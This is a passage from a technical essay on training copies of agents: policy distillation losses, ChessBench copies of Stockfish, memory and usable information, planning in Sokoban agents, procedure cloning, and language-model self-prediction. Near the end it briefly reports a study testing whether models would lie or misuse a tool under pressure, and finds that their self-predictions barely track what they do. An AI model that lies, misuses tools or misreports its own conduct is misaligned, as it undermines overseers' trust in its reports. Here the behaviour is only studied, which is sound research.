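For the three estimates above, the labels would be:

| Label | Action rated 2.00 | Action rated 1.99 | Action rated 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 100% | 0% | 0% |
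| $\tau = 1$ | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 73.1% | 26.9% | under 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the actions get almost equal probabilities. At 0.01, the value that worked best in *Policy Distillation*, the label clearly shows the agent's choice and still shows that the runner-up was close. Classifiers usually need a higher temperature to bring out the other classes, because their probabilities are so concentrated on one.

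In the game Breakout, students the same size as the agent reached 34% of its score with squared error, 78% with the best-action penalty and 95% with the KL divergence. In Q\*bert they reached 122%, 148% and 155% respectively, while in Freeway and Pong all three losses gave scores within about 6% of the agent's. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still uses the KL divergence with a low temperature, and *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the more common choice for policies that involve chance.

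However, the Atari scores measure task performance, so they rank the losses by how well the student plays, not by how closely it copies the agent. A student with 155% of the agent's score must behave differently from it somewhere important. The probabilities can also mislead. A DQN that always takes its highest-rated action has no 73:27 preference; the researcher created those numbers by setting the temperature to 0.01. If the copy gives two actions similar probabilities, their order may come from the agent, but the size of the gap depends partly on the temperature. For an agent that samples its actions from a softmax, the labels should use the agent's own temperature, because any other would misrepresent its policy.

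### Weighting errors by their cost

The agent's full action probabilities show when actions are nearly tied, but not which mistakes would lose the most reward. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) adds that information when copying an agent with a linear policy, which a person can read as a list of weights. A linear policy is usually too simple to match the agent in every state, so the aim is for its errors to occur in states where they lose little reward.

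Their method uses the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ than from following its usual policy in state $s$. (Here $Q$ and $V$ are expected future rewards.) They start from a known lower bound on the difference in performance between two policies, which contains an advantage term and a penalty for the distance between the policies. In a simplified form, training makes the following quantity large:

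$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a G_\omega(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\Big] \;-\; \eta \sum_{s,a}\big(G_\omega(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

The first term rewards the copy for choosing actions that the agent rates highly, in proportion to how much those actions matter. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, rewards it for resembling the agent.

The two terms can conflict. The agent at the junction goes left with probability 0.7. Suppose that left brings $d$ more reward than right. If the copy can choose any probability there, the formula is largest when the copy goes left with probability $0.7 + d/(4\eta)$, capped at 1. With $\eta = 1$ and $d = 0.4$, that is 0.8. The copy is therefore more decisive than the agent wherever the choice affects the reward, and the exaggeration is severe when $\eta$ is small.

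Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on a pole-balancing task with 100 available actions, many of which had the same effect. Over six training runs, the linear policy earned more reward on average, and its reward varied less, when it was trained with both the imitation and advantage terms than with imitation alone. They attribute this to the advantage, which indicates when different actions are equally good. On a second task, driving a car out of a valley, small errors did little harm and imitation alone was enough.

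Their third agent traded a financial asset using many features of the market. Standard importance scores suggested that most of these features mattered to it. The linear copy amounted to one rule: buy when buy orders at the best price outnumber sell orders, and sell short when the reverse is true. This is a plausible hypothesis about the agent, but the objective also favours rules that make money, so a profitable rule could get large weights even if the agent's decisions depended on much else. Dispoto and colleagues compare profits but do not report how often the linear policy takes the same action as the agent. A useful check would be to fit a linear copy by imitation alone and see whether the same rule appears.

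### Loss, depth and size in the chess copies

The loss mattered less in chess than the target. A value label can be one-hot, with all its weight on a single bin, but then a prediction one bin away is penalised as much as one fifty bins away. The main ChessBench networks instead use HL-Gauss, which *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) adapted from earlier work. HL-Gauss replaces the single value with a bell curve centred on it and weights each bin by the area under the curve within that bin. With the recommended width, a value in the middle of a bin puts about 50% of the label there, 23% on each neighbour and 2% on the next bin out on each side.

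Ruoss and colleagues compared HL-Gauss with one-hot bins and with squared error on a single number. The networks chose Stockfish's move in 61.8%, 61.9% and 58.9% of positions, respectively, and solved 82.0%, 80.6% and 80.8% of puzzles. The ranking of the losses depends on the measure, because squared error was clearly worst at matching Stockfish's moves but about level with one-hot bins on puzzles.

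How often each position appeared in training mattered far more than the prediction target. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings came up repeatedly, the share of matched moves fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. That drop of about 15 percentage points is more than twice the difference between the best and worst targets, although they tested both networks on positions without duplicates, which favours the network trained without them.

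For the test of depth, Ruoss and colleagues changed the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed:

| Layers | Stockfish's best move chosen | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 61.6% | 81.3% |
| 32 | 61.2% | 79.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of different depths because a transformer might learn to carry out successive steps of an iterative procedure, such as search, in successive layers. They conclude that performance increases with depth up to about 16 layers, but the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, and they don't explain why. It may have trained badly, which can't be ruled out with only one result for each depth. The overall rise is compatible with internal search, but also with any other computation that needs several steps. Tests on a chess network's activations would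 be needed to determine whether it looks ahead internally.

Larger networks played better. On the full data set, networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters reached tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 Elo and solved 88.9%, 94.5% and 95.4% of puzzles. The version of Stockfish that supplied the labels was rated 2711 and solved 99.8%. A player rated 412 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% against them, so the largest network was still much weaker than that version of Stockfish. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added only about 40 points, which suggests that size alone would not close the gap quickly. Ruoss and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a transformer designed for chess outperformed theirs at a comparable size and with less computation.

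Atari agents, by contrast, can be copied by much smaller networks. In *Policy Distillation*, students with a quarter of the agent's parameters outscored it on average over ten games, and students with 4% still reached 84% of its score. But a DQN computes its action in a single pass, while Stockfish runs a search, whose result a copy has to approximate with a fixed amount of computation. The network size a copy needs therefore depends on what the agent computes before it acts. If the copy is too small to reproduce all of the agent's behavior, the training objective influences what it leaves out.

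### Repetition, forced wins and the labelling procedure

Making the chess copies larger could not fix their handling of draws by repetition, because their input describes only the current position. A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but a position that has already occurred twice looks the same to the copy as a new one, so it may turn a win into a draw by repeating it. Stockfish receives the previous moves and can avoid this. As a workaround, Ruoss and colleagues check whether the copy's next move would cause such a draw and, if so, set that move's value to 50%. The copy still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

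The labels cause another fault. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but ChessBench converts all of these reports to a win percentage of 100%, so mate in three and mate in five get the same label. The copy has no memory of its previous moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any, and it sometimes draws or even loses a won game. The remedy in its games against people and bots was to consult Stockfish whenever the copy's top five moves all had predicted values above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from the agent being copied.

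Even a perfect copy would reproduce the procedure that generated the labels, which is an unusual way to run Stockfish. The engine spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including moves it would normally discard at once. Its rating rose from 2711 to 2935 when it had about the same total time, 1.5 seconds per position, to divide freely. During labelling, it also kept stored results from one move to the next, so its estimates were less accurate for the moves it examined first. A regularity in the copy may come from this procedure and have no counterpart in Stockfish in normal use.

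### What imitating a search leaves out

A more recent network, from the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero, learns to imitate a search instead of predicting a one-hot label. The project uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising continuations and counts its visits to each move. The network learns to predict each move's share of those visits, so if the search splits its visits between two good moves, the label gives weight to both.

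*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes two ways training on visit shares fails to prepare a network to play without search. The shares are only a rough guide to which move is most likely to win when no search will follow. The training positions also come from games played with search, but a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

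Their results show why it is useful to look beyond the network's top choice. On 100,000 puzzles, the network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, and in 71% of those the winning move was its second choice. A score based only on the top choice would not distinguish these near misses from positions where the network ranked the winning move much lower. However, these figures compare the network's moves with the puzzle solutions, so they do not directly measure agreement with the original search.

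Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further through self-play without search. They compared several ways of keeping its moves varied, including an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves, and a penalty for dropping moves to which the original network gave high probability. They also trained one version directly on puzzle solutions. The solution probability in the table is the chance (as a geometric mean) that the network would play the whole solution if it sampled moves from its own probabilities.

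| Further training | Puzzles solved | Solution probability | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 0.660 | – |
| Self-play with entropy bonus | 94.90% | 0.222 | −5.8 |
| Self-play with penalty for dropped moves | 94.87% | 0.759 | +11.7 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.80% | not given | −258.0 |

The two self-play networks started from the same weights and solve almost the same share of puzzles, but one gives the solutions more than three times as much probability as the other does. A researcher who recorded only their top moves in these puzzles would hardly notice the difference. The version in the last row has the best puzzle results but became much weaker over whole games, so a comparison can depend on which positions are tested.

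Self-play also makes the network a less reliable guide to the original search, because training no longer requires it to match the search and it may differ wherever that wins games.

### Comparing copies with different objectives

With unlimited data and capacity, all three ChessBench targets should lead to roughly the same best move, because they all derive from Stockfish's evaluations. The copies could still differ wherever their targets don't determine the output, as with illegal moves. A program normally restricts the copies to legal moves. Without that restriction, the clone's top choice was legal in 99.5% of test positions, but the move-value copy's was legal in only 0.5%. The move-value copy was never trained to evaluate illegal moves, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. Researchers who tested only one of these copies might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a copy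 of Stockfish learns the rules of chess, depending on which one they tested.

Strong players who studied games by the largest copy of Stockfish described its style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices for long-term gain, and distinct from Stockfish's. One of the sacrifices was unsound according to Stockfish's analysis. Someone who had only the copy might have attributed the frequent sacrifices to Stockfish. The difference in style could come from the prediction target, the network's limited accuracy or its lack of search, and one copy is not enough to tell these causes apart.

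The 2019 paper *Distilling Policy Distillation* found that subtle differences between distillation methods can drastically change both performance and the objective that training actually optimises. Training copies on at least two objectives, with several random starting points for each, is therefore a sensible precaution. If a feature appears in every copy trained on one objective and in none trained on the other, the objective probably caused it. If the feature varies between runs with the same objective, it is probably due to chance in training.

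A feature that all the copies share is more likely to be true of the agent, but it could also come from something else the copies have in common. Stockfish can detect repetition, for example, but none of its three copies can, because they all receive the same incomplete input. Only testing the agent itself can rule out a shared error like this.

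## What does a copy miss without the agent's memory, search or plans?

The chess copies could not detect repetition because their input did not include the earlier positions. Any copy that receives only the current observation has the same problem if the agent has a memory. Suppose a lamp at the start of a corridor shines red or green, each half the time. At the far end, the agent turns left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. The lamp is out of sight by then, so the copy receives the same input in both cases. The best it can do is give each turn a probability of 0.5, and a larger network or more training would not help.

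Memory therefore raises the floor under the copy's loss. Let $S$ be the observation, $M$ what the agent remembers and $A$ its action. The agent's own entropy is $H(A\mid S,M)$, but a copy without the memory cannot get below $H(A\mid S)$. The gap between them is the information that the memory adds:

$$I(A;M\mid S) = H(A\mid S) - H(A\mid S,M)$$

In the corridor, the agent's entropy is zero, but the lowest average loss the copy can reach is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. A researcher who estimates the agent's entropy by running it repeatedly on a stored observation therefore has to restore the agent's memory before each run. Otherwise, the estimate will apply to a different situation.

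One remedy is to give the copy earlier observations. What an agent has seen and done since the start of an episode normally determines what it remembers, so the full record contains everything in the memory. The last four frames contain it only if the lamp was still visible in one of them. (A longer record also makes the copycat shortcut easier to learn.)

When a chess agent uses search, its copy may receive all the information it needs to predict the agent's move, because the position, the rules and the search program together determine that move. But a network of limited size may still be unable to work out the move from its input.

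### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information is the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, but it assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, so it does not capture this difficulty. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, even if nobody can read it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the predictor.

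They start by choosing a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that somebody is able to use. For an agent and its copy, $\mathcal{V}$ could be all networks with a given architecture. The next quantity is the lowest expected loss that any member $f$ of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

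The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers that loss, where $\varnothing$ stands for no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

With the observation as $X$ and the action as $Y$, $\mathcal{V}$-information is the loss of the best predictor that does not use the observation, minus the loss of the best copy in the family. Xu and colleagues require that members of the family can always ignore their input, so the difference is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With linear predictors and a suitable model of the errors, it equals the best achievable $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$.

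Suppose an agent goes left when two lamps match and right when they differ, and all four lamp combinations are equally common. A logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, so the best it can do with the two lamps is always give each action a 50% probability. The lamps therefore give it no usable information. Adding a third input indicating whether the lamps match raises the usable information to 0.693 nats, the maximum for a choice between two equally common actions, even though this input can be worked out from the first two.

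This increase is impossible under Shannon's measure, because no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$ (the data processing inequality). $\mathcal{V}$-information can increase because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing an input makes the information it already contains easier to use. A search does the same for a chess position. The position and the program may already fully determine the chosen line of play, but a small network can read the next move from that line immediately.

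The definition limits the predictors but assumes that we know their expected loss exactly. In practice there are $N$ recorded examples, and Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ satisfies

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

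The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family can fit random noise in $N$ examples, so it is larger for more flexible predictors. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. A copy's expected loss on new episodes is never lower than that of the best member of its family. If a copy predicts poorly from observations, the cause may be that the observations lack the needed information, that the network is too small, or that it was not trained enough.

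### Predicting the next five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much an agent's internal state helps in predicting its actions. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. It always sees the whole board.

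The experiment used four kinds of agent, each trained for 25 million steps. MuZero learns a model of the game and runs a Monte Carlo tree search in it before each move. Thinker learns both a model and how to use it. DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) has no explicit model or search. It is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next and runs several rounds of computation, called ticks, per move. Earlier research had found that DRC agents behave as if they plan. The fourth kind, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, has no model, no search and, in this experiment, no memory.

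The predictors were neural networks that predicted the agent's next five actions from the current board and action. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. A second task was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. Chung and colleagues trained the predictors on up to 50,000 transitions and tested them on 10,000, first without and then with part of the agent's internal state.

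| Agent | Internal state given to the predictor | Next five actions | Blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | the line of play its search visited most | 40% → 87% | clear gain |
| Thinker | all its simulated lines of play and a summary of the search | similar gain | clear gain |
| DRC | its memory at every tick | moderate gain | no gain |
| IMPALA | its last convolutional layer | small to moderate gain | no gain |

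Chung and colleagues call the gain for IMPALA moderate in the paper but minimal in their conference slides. They suggest that DRC and IMPALA may not represent the blue tile at all because it doesn't affect the reward.

If errors at the five steps were independent, 40% accuracy over all five would correspond to about 83% accuracy per action, and 87% to about 97%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that gets the route wrong will probably get several moves wrong in a row. Without assuming independence, the average accuracy per action could be anywhere from 40% to 88% in the first case, and from 87% to 97% in the second.

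The jump from 40% to 87% is only a rough measure of what a copy loses when it cannot see the plan. MuZero's most-visited line of play lists the predicted boards, actions and rewards for the next five steps, so the predictor can mostly read off the actions. MuZero searches again before every move and may then choose a different action, and the 87% mostly reflects how seldom it does. A useful comparison would be to copy the actions straight from the line of play, without a trained predictor.

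The 40% also does not show that the board lacks the necessary information. The game is deterministic, the board is fully visible, and the agents always took their most probable action, so the board should almost determine the next five moves of a fixed MuZero agent. The predictor failed to extract them, and 50,000 transitions may be too few to learn from. If a level takes 30 moves, they cover fewer than 1,700 levels. Training larger predictors on much more data would help to show whether the board lacks the information or the predictor failed to extract it. If the score from the board alone approached 87%, the plan was only supplying what a better-trained predictor could work out from the board.

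These predictors also had a different task from a copy's. They received the agent's current action as an input and forecast the five actions after it, whereas a copy predicts the current action. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a copy would match the agent's actions, which might be far more than 40% of the time.

IMPALA provides the clearest evidence that an agent's internal states can help a predictor without adding information. This agent has no memory, so its last layer is a function of the current board, which the predictor already had. Any real gain must therefore come from having the same information in a more usable form. DRC's memory could also contain information that is missing from the current board, such as which of two equally good routes the agent has started on. Chung and colleagues did not determine whether DRC's gain came from stored plans or from a representation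 that was merely easier to learn from.

### Simulating the agent

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a separate world model to predict how the board changes, let the agent play five moves inside it, and gave the resulting sequence to the predictor. Predictions for these two agents became more accurate than those for MuZero and Thinker based on their plans. For IMPALA, the board, the agent and the world model again determine everything in the simulated sequence.

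The method requires the agent's policy and a good model of its surroundings. To test the second requirement, Chung and colleagues made the world model inaccurate in three ways. They made it much smaller, randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing (which the deterministic model could not represent), and showed the agent up to one square from its true position. Action predictions generally worsened less when they used the plans of MuZero and Thinker than when they used simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Results for the blue tile were mixed.

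They suggest that a plan can still be sound when the predicted board contains errors, since MuZero's search mainly depends on accurate rewards and values. But a simulated agent must choose its actions from the faulty board. In one example, the small model let a box pass through a wall. An agent that has never seen such a board may do something it would never do in the real game. The comparison used plans for one pair of agents and simulation for the other, with only one trained agent of each type per test, so it can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the agent.

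### Plans inside DRC agents

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later answered much of the question about DRC's memory in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a DRC network with three layers and three ticks per move. Six extra steps of computation before the first move let it solve another 4.7% of levels. The agent also sometimes paces in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent apparently paces to gain time to compute.

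A copy without memory has trouble reproducing pacing, even though it can see the whole board. The board looks the same before and after the agent paces in a loop, but the agent acts differently the second time. A copy that always takes its most probable action for the current board would either never start the loop or never leave it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues make the same point about a memoryless network they trained for comparison, which almost never paced.

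Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in another DRC agent using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given the raw board. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the agent had made information about its future moves usable by a linear predictor. The probes' accuracy also improved when Bush and colleagues gave the agent extra time before its first move.

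A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' vectors to the memory to mark the short route as unused and direct the agent down the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained, random probes.

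| Layer changed | Agent takes long route (trained / random) | Box takes long route (trained / random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between repetitions, but the trained vectors redirected the agent much more often. The 2024 experiments by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues show why this second step, editing the memory, is necessary. Their probe for the agent's own direction predicted well, with an F1 score (which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) of 72.3%, but editing the memory with it changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. The probe for the direction of the boxes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and editing with it worked in 43.7% of cases. The researchers concluded that the network stores a plan that affects its actions,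 but they found very little internal evidence of a search that compares several plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, high values mark squares where a box or the agent will later move in some direction. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. At an obstacle it produces negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. Competing directions suppress one another until one dominates. Their main analysis covers one network, but they found the same kinds of channels and path-extending weights in four others.

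They also measured how much the agent depends on plans from earlier moves. At each move, they erased the previous contents of chosen channels and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The agent therefore relies on stored plans even though everything it needs to solve the puzzle is on the board. In a later conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they reported that the network could no longer select a plan when they removed the connections between competing directions. This result provides some of the evidence for plan selection that was missing in 2024.

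A copy without memory would have to rebuild the plan at every move. A large enough network may be able to do this, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent whose feedforward network has no recurrent memory.

### Training a copy on the intermediate steps

If the agent uses a known search procedure, a researcher can record its intermediate steps and teach them to the copy. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, call this procedure cloning. Let $x_0,\dots,x_L$ be snapshots of the computation that leads from observation $s$ to action $a$. The copy learns to predict each snapshot from the ones before it, and then the action:

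$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = -\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\log G_\omega(x_\ell\mid x_{<\ell}, s) \;-\; \log G_\omega(a\mid x_0,\dots,x_L,s)$$

Behavioural cloning drops the sum and predicts the action from $s$ alone. After training, a procedure clone receives only the observation and generates the snapshots itself.

The first experiment used mazes, with breadth-first search as the expert. This search spreads outward from the start until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. Each snapshot was a map showing the squares visited so far and the move that led to each one. A network learned to turn one map into the next and repeated this step until the trace reached the agent's square and gave the move to make.

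In tests on 32-by-32 mazes, an ordinary clone solved almost all of its training mazes but none of the ten new ones, which the procedure clone could navigate. The ordinary clone had enough capacity for the training mazes, and the layout was fully visible, so the problem was that it failed to generalise. It had learned moves for particular mazes without learning a usable method for finding moves in others.

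Yang and colleagues also trained a clone to predict the search maps as a side task, from the same input as the action. The side task helped in mazes of 16 by 16 squares but not in the larger ones. A network with a side task can produce correct maps and still choose its action without using them, whereas a procedure clone has to compute the action from the maps.

Procedure cloning brings a copy closer to the agent's mechanism by training it on recorded steps of the agent's computation, but it doesn't constrain how the network gets from one recorded step to the next. In small versions of Atari games, the expert ran a Monte Carlo tree search. Recording the whole search was impractical, so Yang and colleagues kept only its final line of play and the board at the end of it. The copy learned to generate that plan backwards from the goal, without the many simulations that produced it. When the researchers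 made the games less predictable by sometimes repeating the previous action, the copy earned more reward than the search, so it cannot have matched the search in those games.

The method also requires intermediate steps that researchers can record and interpret, and in a trained network they have to identify those steps first. For the DRC agent, the path channels would be an obvious candidate, and one could train a copy to predict them before it predicts the move.

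### Can a language model predict itself better than a copy can?

A language model can answer questions about its own behaviour, so it might be able to report internal states that an outside predictor has no access to. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by comparing a model with a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. They asked hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of the first model's answer to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

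In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was then trained on the same number and mix of examples about the fine-tuned Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

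In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

They propose that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would answer and then extracting the requested property. This would explain why the model failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write. It would also help explain why Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does, since Llama's weights already compute those answers, while GPT-4o has to learn an approximation from examples. Chung and colleagues' predictors similarly had to guess what a simulation could play out.

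GPT-4o was also trained on less information than a copy would normally get. It learned from only the requested property of each answer, such as a single character, and not from the full answer. A copy trained on Llama's complete outputs might have predicted Llama better, so the gap does not measure how much information behaviour in general leaves out. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if challenged. It scored 74.5%, and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

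Later findings conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that a model is simply most similar to itself. It argues that models do predict themselves better because they can access their own learned abstractions, but that this does not require awareness of their own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed and cites Song and colleagues (2025), who found that models' judgments of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities for the sentence no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

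*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best recent support for privileged access. A model's explanations of its own answers helped outside predictors more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Access to their written reasoning may have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any, also showed the advantage.

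*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), however, repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models on different tasks and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models how they would behave under pressure, such as whether they would lie or misuse a tool. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28, so they seemed to draw on general knowledge of AI systems. This behaviour is more complicated than the second character of an output, and a model may be unable to simulate it before answering. That would reconcile Blandfort's result with that of Binder and colleagues, though not obviously with the positive result on explanations.

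Reading a language model's activations does not guarantee better predictions either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a strong language model could predict if an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictor saw the original conversation, and in some conditions could also use one of three tools that describe the other model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's output, they found a causal link between the two described for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Chung and colleagues' predictors had an easier task, because they trained on thousands of examples that paired internal states with the actions that followed,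 and MuZero's plan already contained those actions.

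## How can a copy that is itself a neural network explain anything?

Even a copy that receives every input it needs may be as hard to understand as the agent, so one could object that training it only replaces one opaque network with another. The largest chess copy has 270 million parameters, and a person who inspected them would learn little about why the copy prefers a move, let alone why Stockfish does.

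The objection holds for a single large copy, but researchers can design the copy as they like, which they usually can't do with the agent. They can withhold one of its inputs, limit its memory to one or two numbers, make it compare each situation with stored examples, or train it on many agents at once. They can learn something from each of these designs without reading all the weights.

### Comparing copies that differ in one respect

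A researcher can leave the weights unread and compare scores. One copy receives all the inputs, another receives all of them except $X$, and everything else stays the same. The difference between their losses on new episodes,

$$\Delta_X = \mathcal{L}_{\text{without }X} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{with }X},$$

estimates how much usable information $X$ adds to the other inputs. In the corridor with the coloured lamp, a positive difference for the earlier observations would show that something before the turn helps to predict it. Each version needs several training runs, because a difference smaller than the spread between runs means nothing.

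A small difference is harder to interpret. The lift agent's observation contains the longest wait twice, as a flag and in the times since each button press, so a copy that lacks only one of them may predict the agent's actions just as well. $\Delta_X$ can therefore be zero for an input the agent relies on completely, and only intervening on the agent can show which input it uses.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) compared restricted predictors in this way. Its network, ToMnet, predicts how many different agents behave in small mazes. ToMnet's character net summarises what an agent did in past episodes, and its mental state net summarises the current episode so far. The full network made better predictions than versions that lacked one or both parts. This fits how the researchers had built the agents, some of which had a memory. But the current episode would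 also help to predict agents without memory, since it gives further clues about which agent is acting. Repeating the comparison with a separate predictor for each agent would remove that ambiguity.

Researchers can also restrict a network that learns the task itself. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes recurrent networks that learned a task people had also done. Each network had a different set of limits, such as a limited working memory. Without limits, the networks found an optimal strategy that differed considerably from people's. The network whose responses were closest to people's had all the limits the researchers had inferred from human behaviour. These networks were not trained on people's choices, so the result shows which limits produce human-like behaviour, but not which information a copy needs to predict that behaviour.

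The effect of one restriction can depend on the others. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals. Having a separate set of weights for each combination of action and outcome improved the predictions of networks with one unit, but made little difference in networks with two or more. Someone who had tested only one-unit networks might have concluded that the separate weights captured something essential about the animals.

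### Copies small enough to plot

Ji-An and colleagues used such small networks because a person can plot the entire memory of each one. In the simplest of their tasks, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action brings a reward more often than the other, for example 70% of the time versus 30%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning. The copy receives the previous action and its outcome, and predicts the next choice. It has $d$ recurrent units and carries only their $d$ values from one trial to the next.

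Very few units were enough. In two of the three animal tasks, one or two units gave the best predictions for most animals, and the third took one to four. People did more complicated tasks, and predicting their choices took 5 to 20 units. Ji-An and colleagues also fitted more than 30 established models of learning to the animal tasks, and the small networks predicted better than every model with the same number of changing variables.

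With one unit, the copy's memory amounts to its current preference between actions $A_1$ and $A_2$, which one can write as log odds:

$$L(t) = \log\frac{\Pr_t(A_1)}{\Pr_t(A_2)}$$

Ji-An and colleagues plot the change in $L$ after each kind of trial against its value before the trial. Different learning rules produce different plots. A Bayesian learner is given the two reward probabilities, 70% and 30%, and updates its belief about which action has which. A model-free learner, without those probabilities, only moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward it receives. In the simplest version, the values of the two actions are always opposite, so one number describes both. The table shows the calculations for one trial, using a learning rate of 0.2 for the model-free learner and ignoring the possibility that the reward probabilities swap.

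| | Bayesian belief that $A_1$ is better | Model-free value of $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After $A_1$ without reward | 0.63 | 0.40 |
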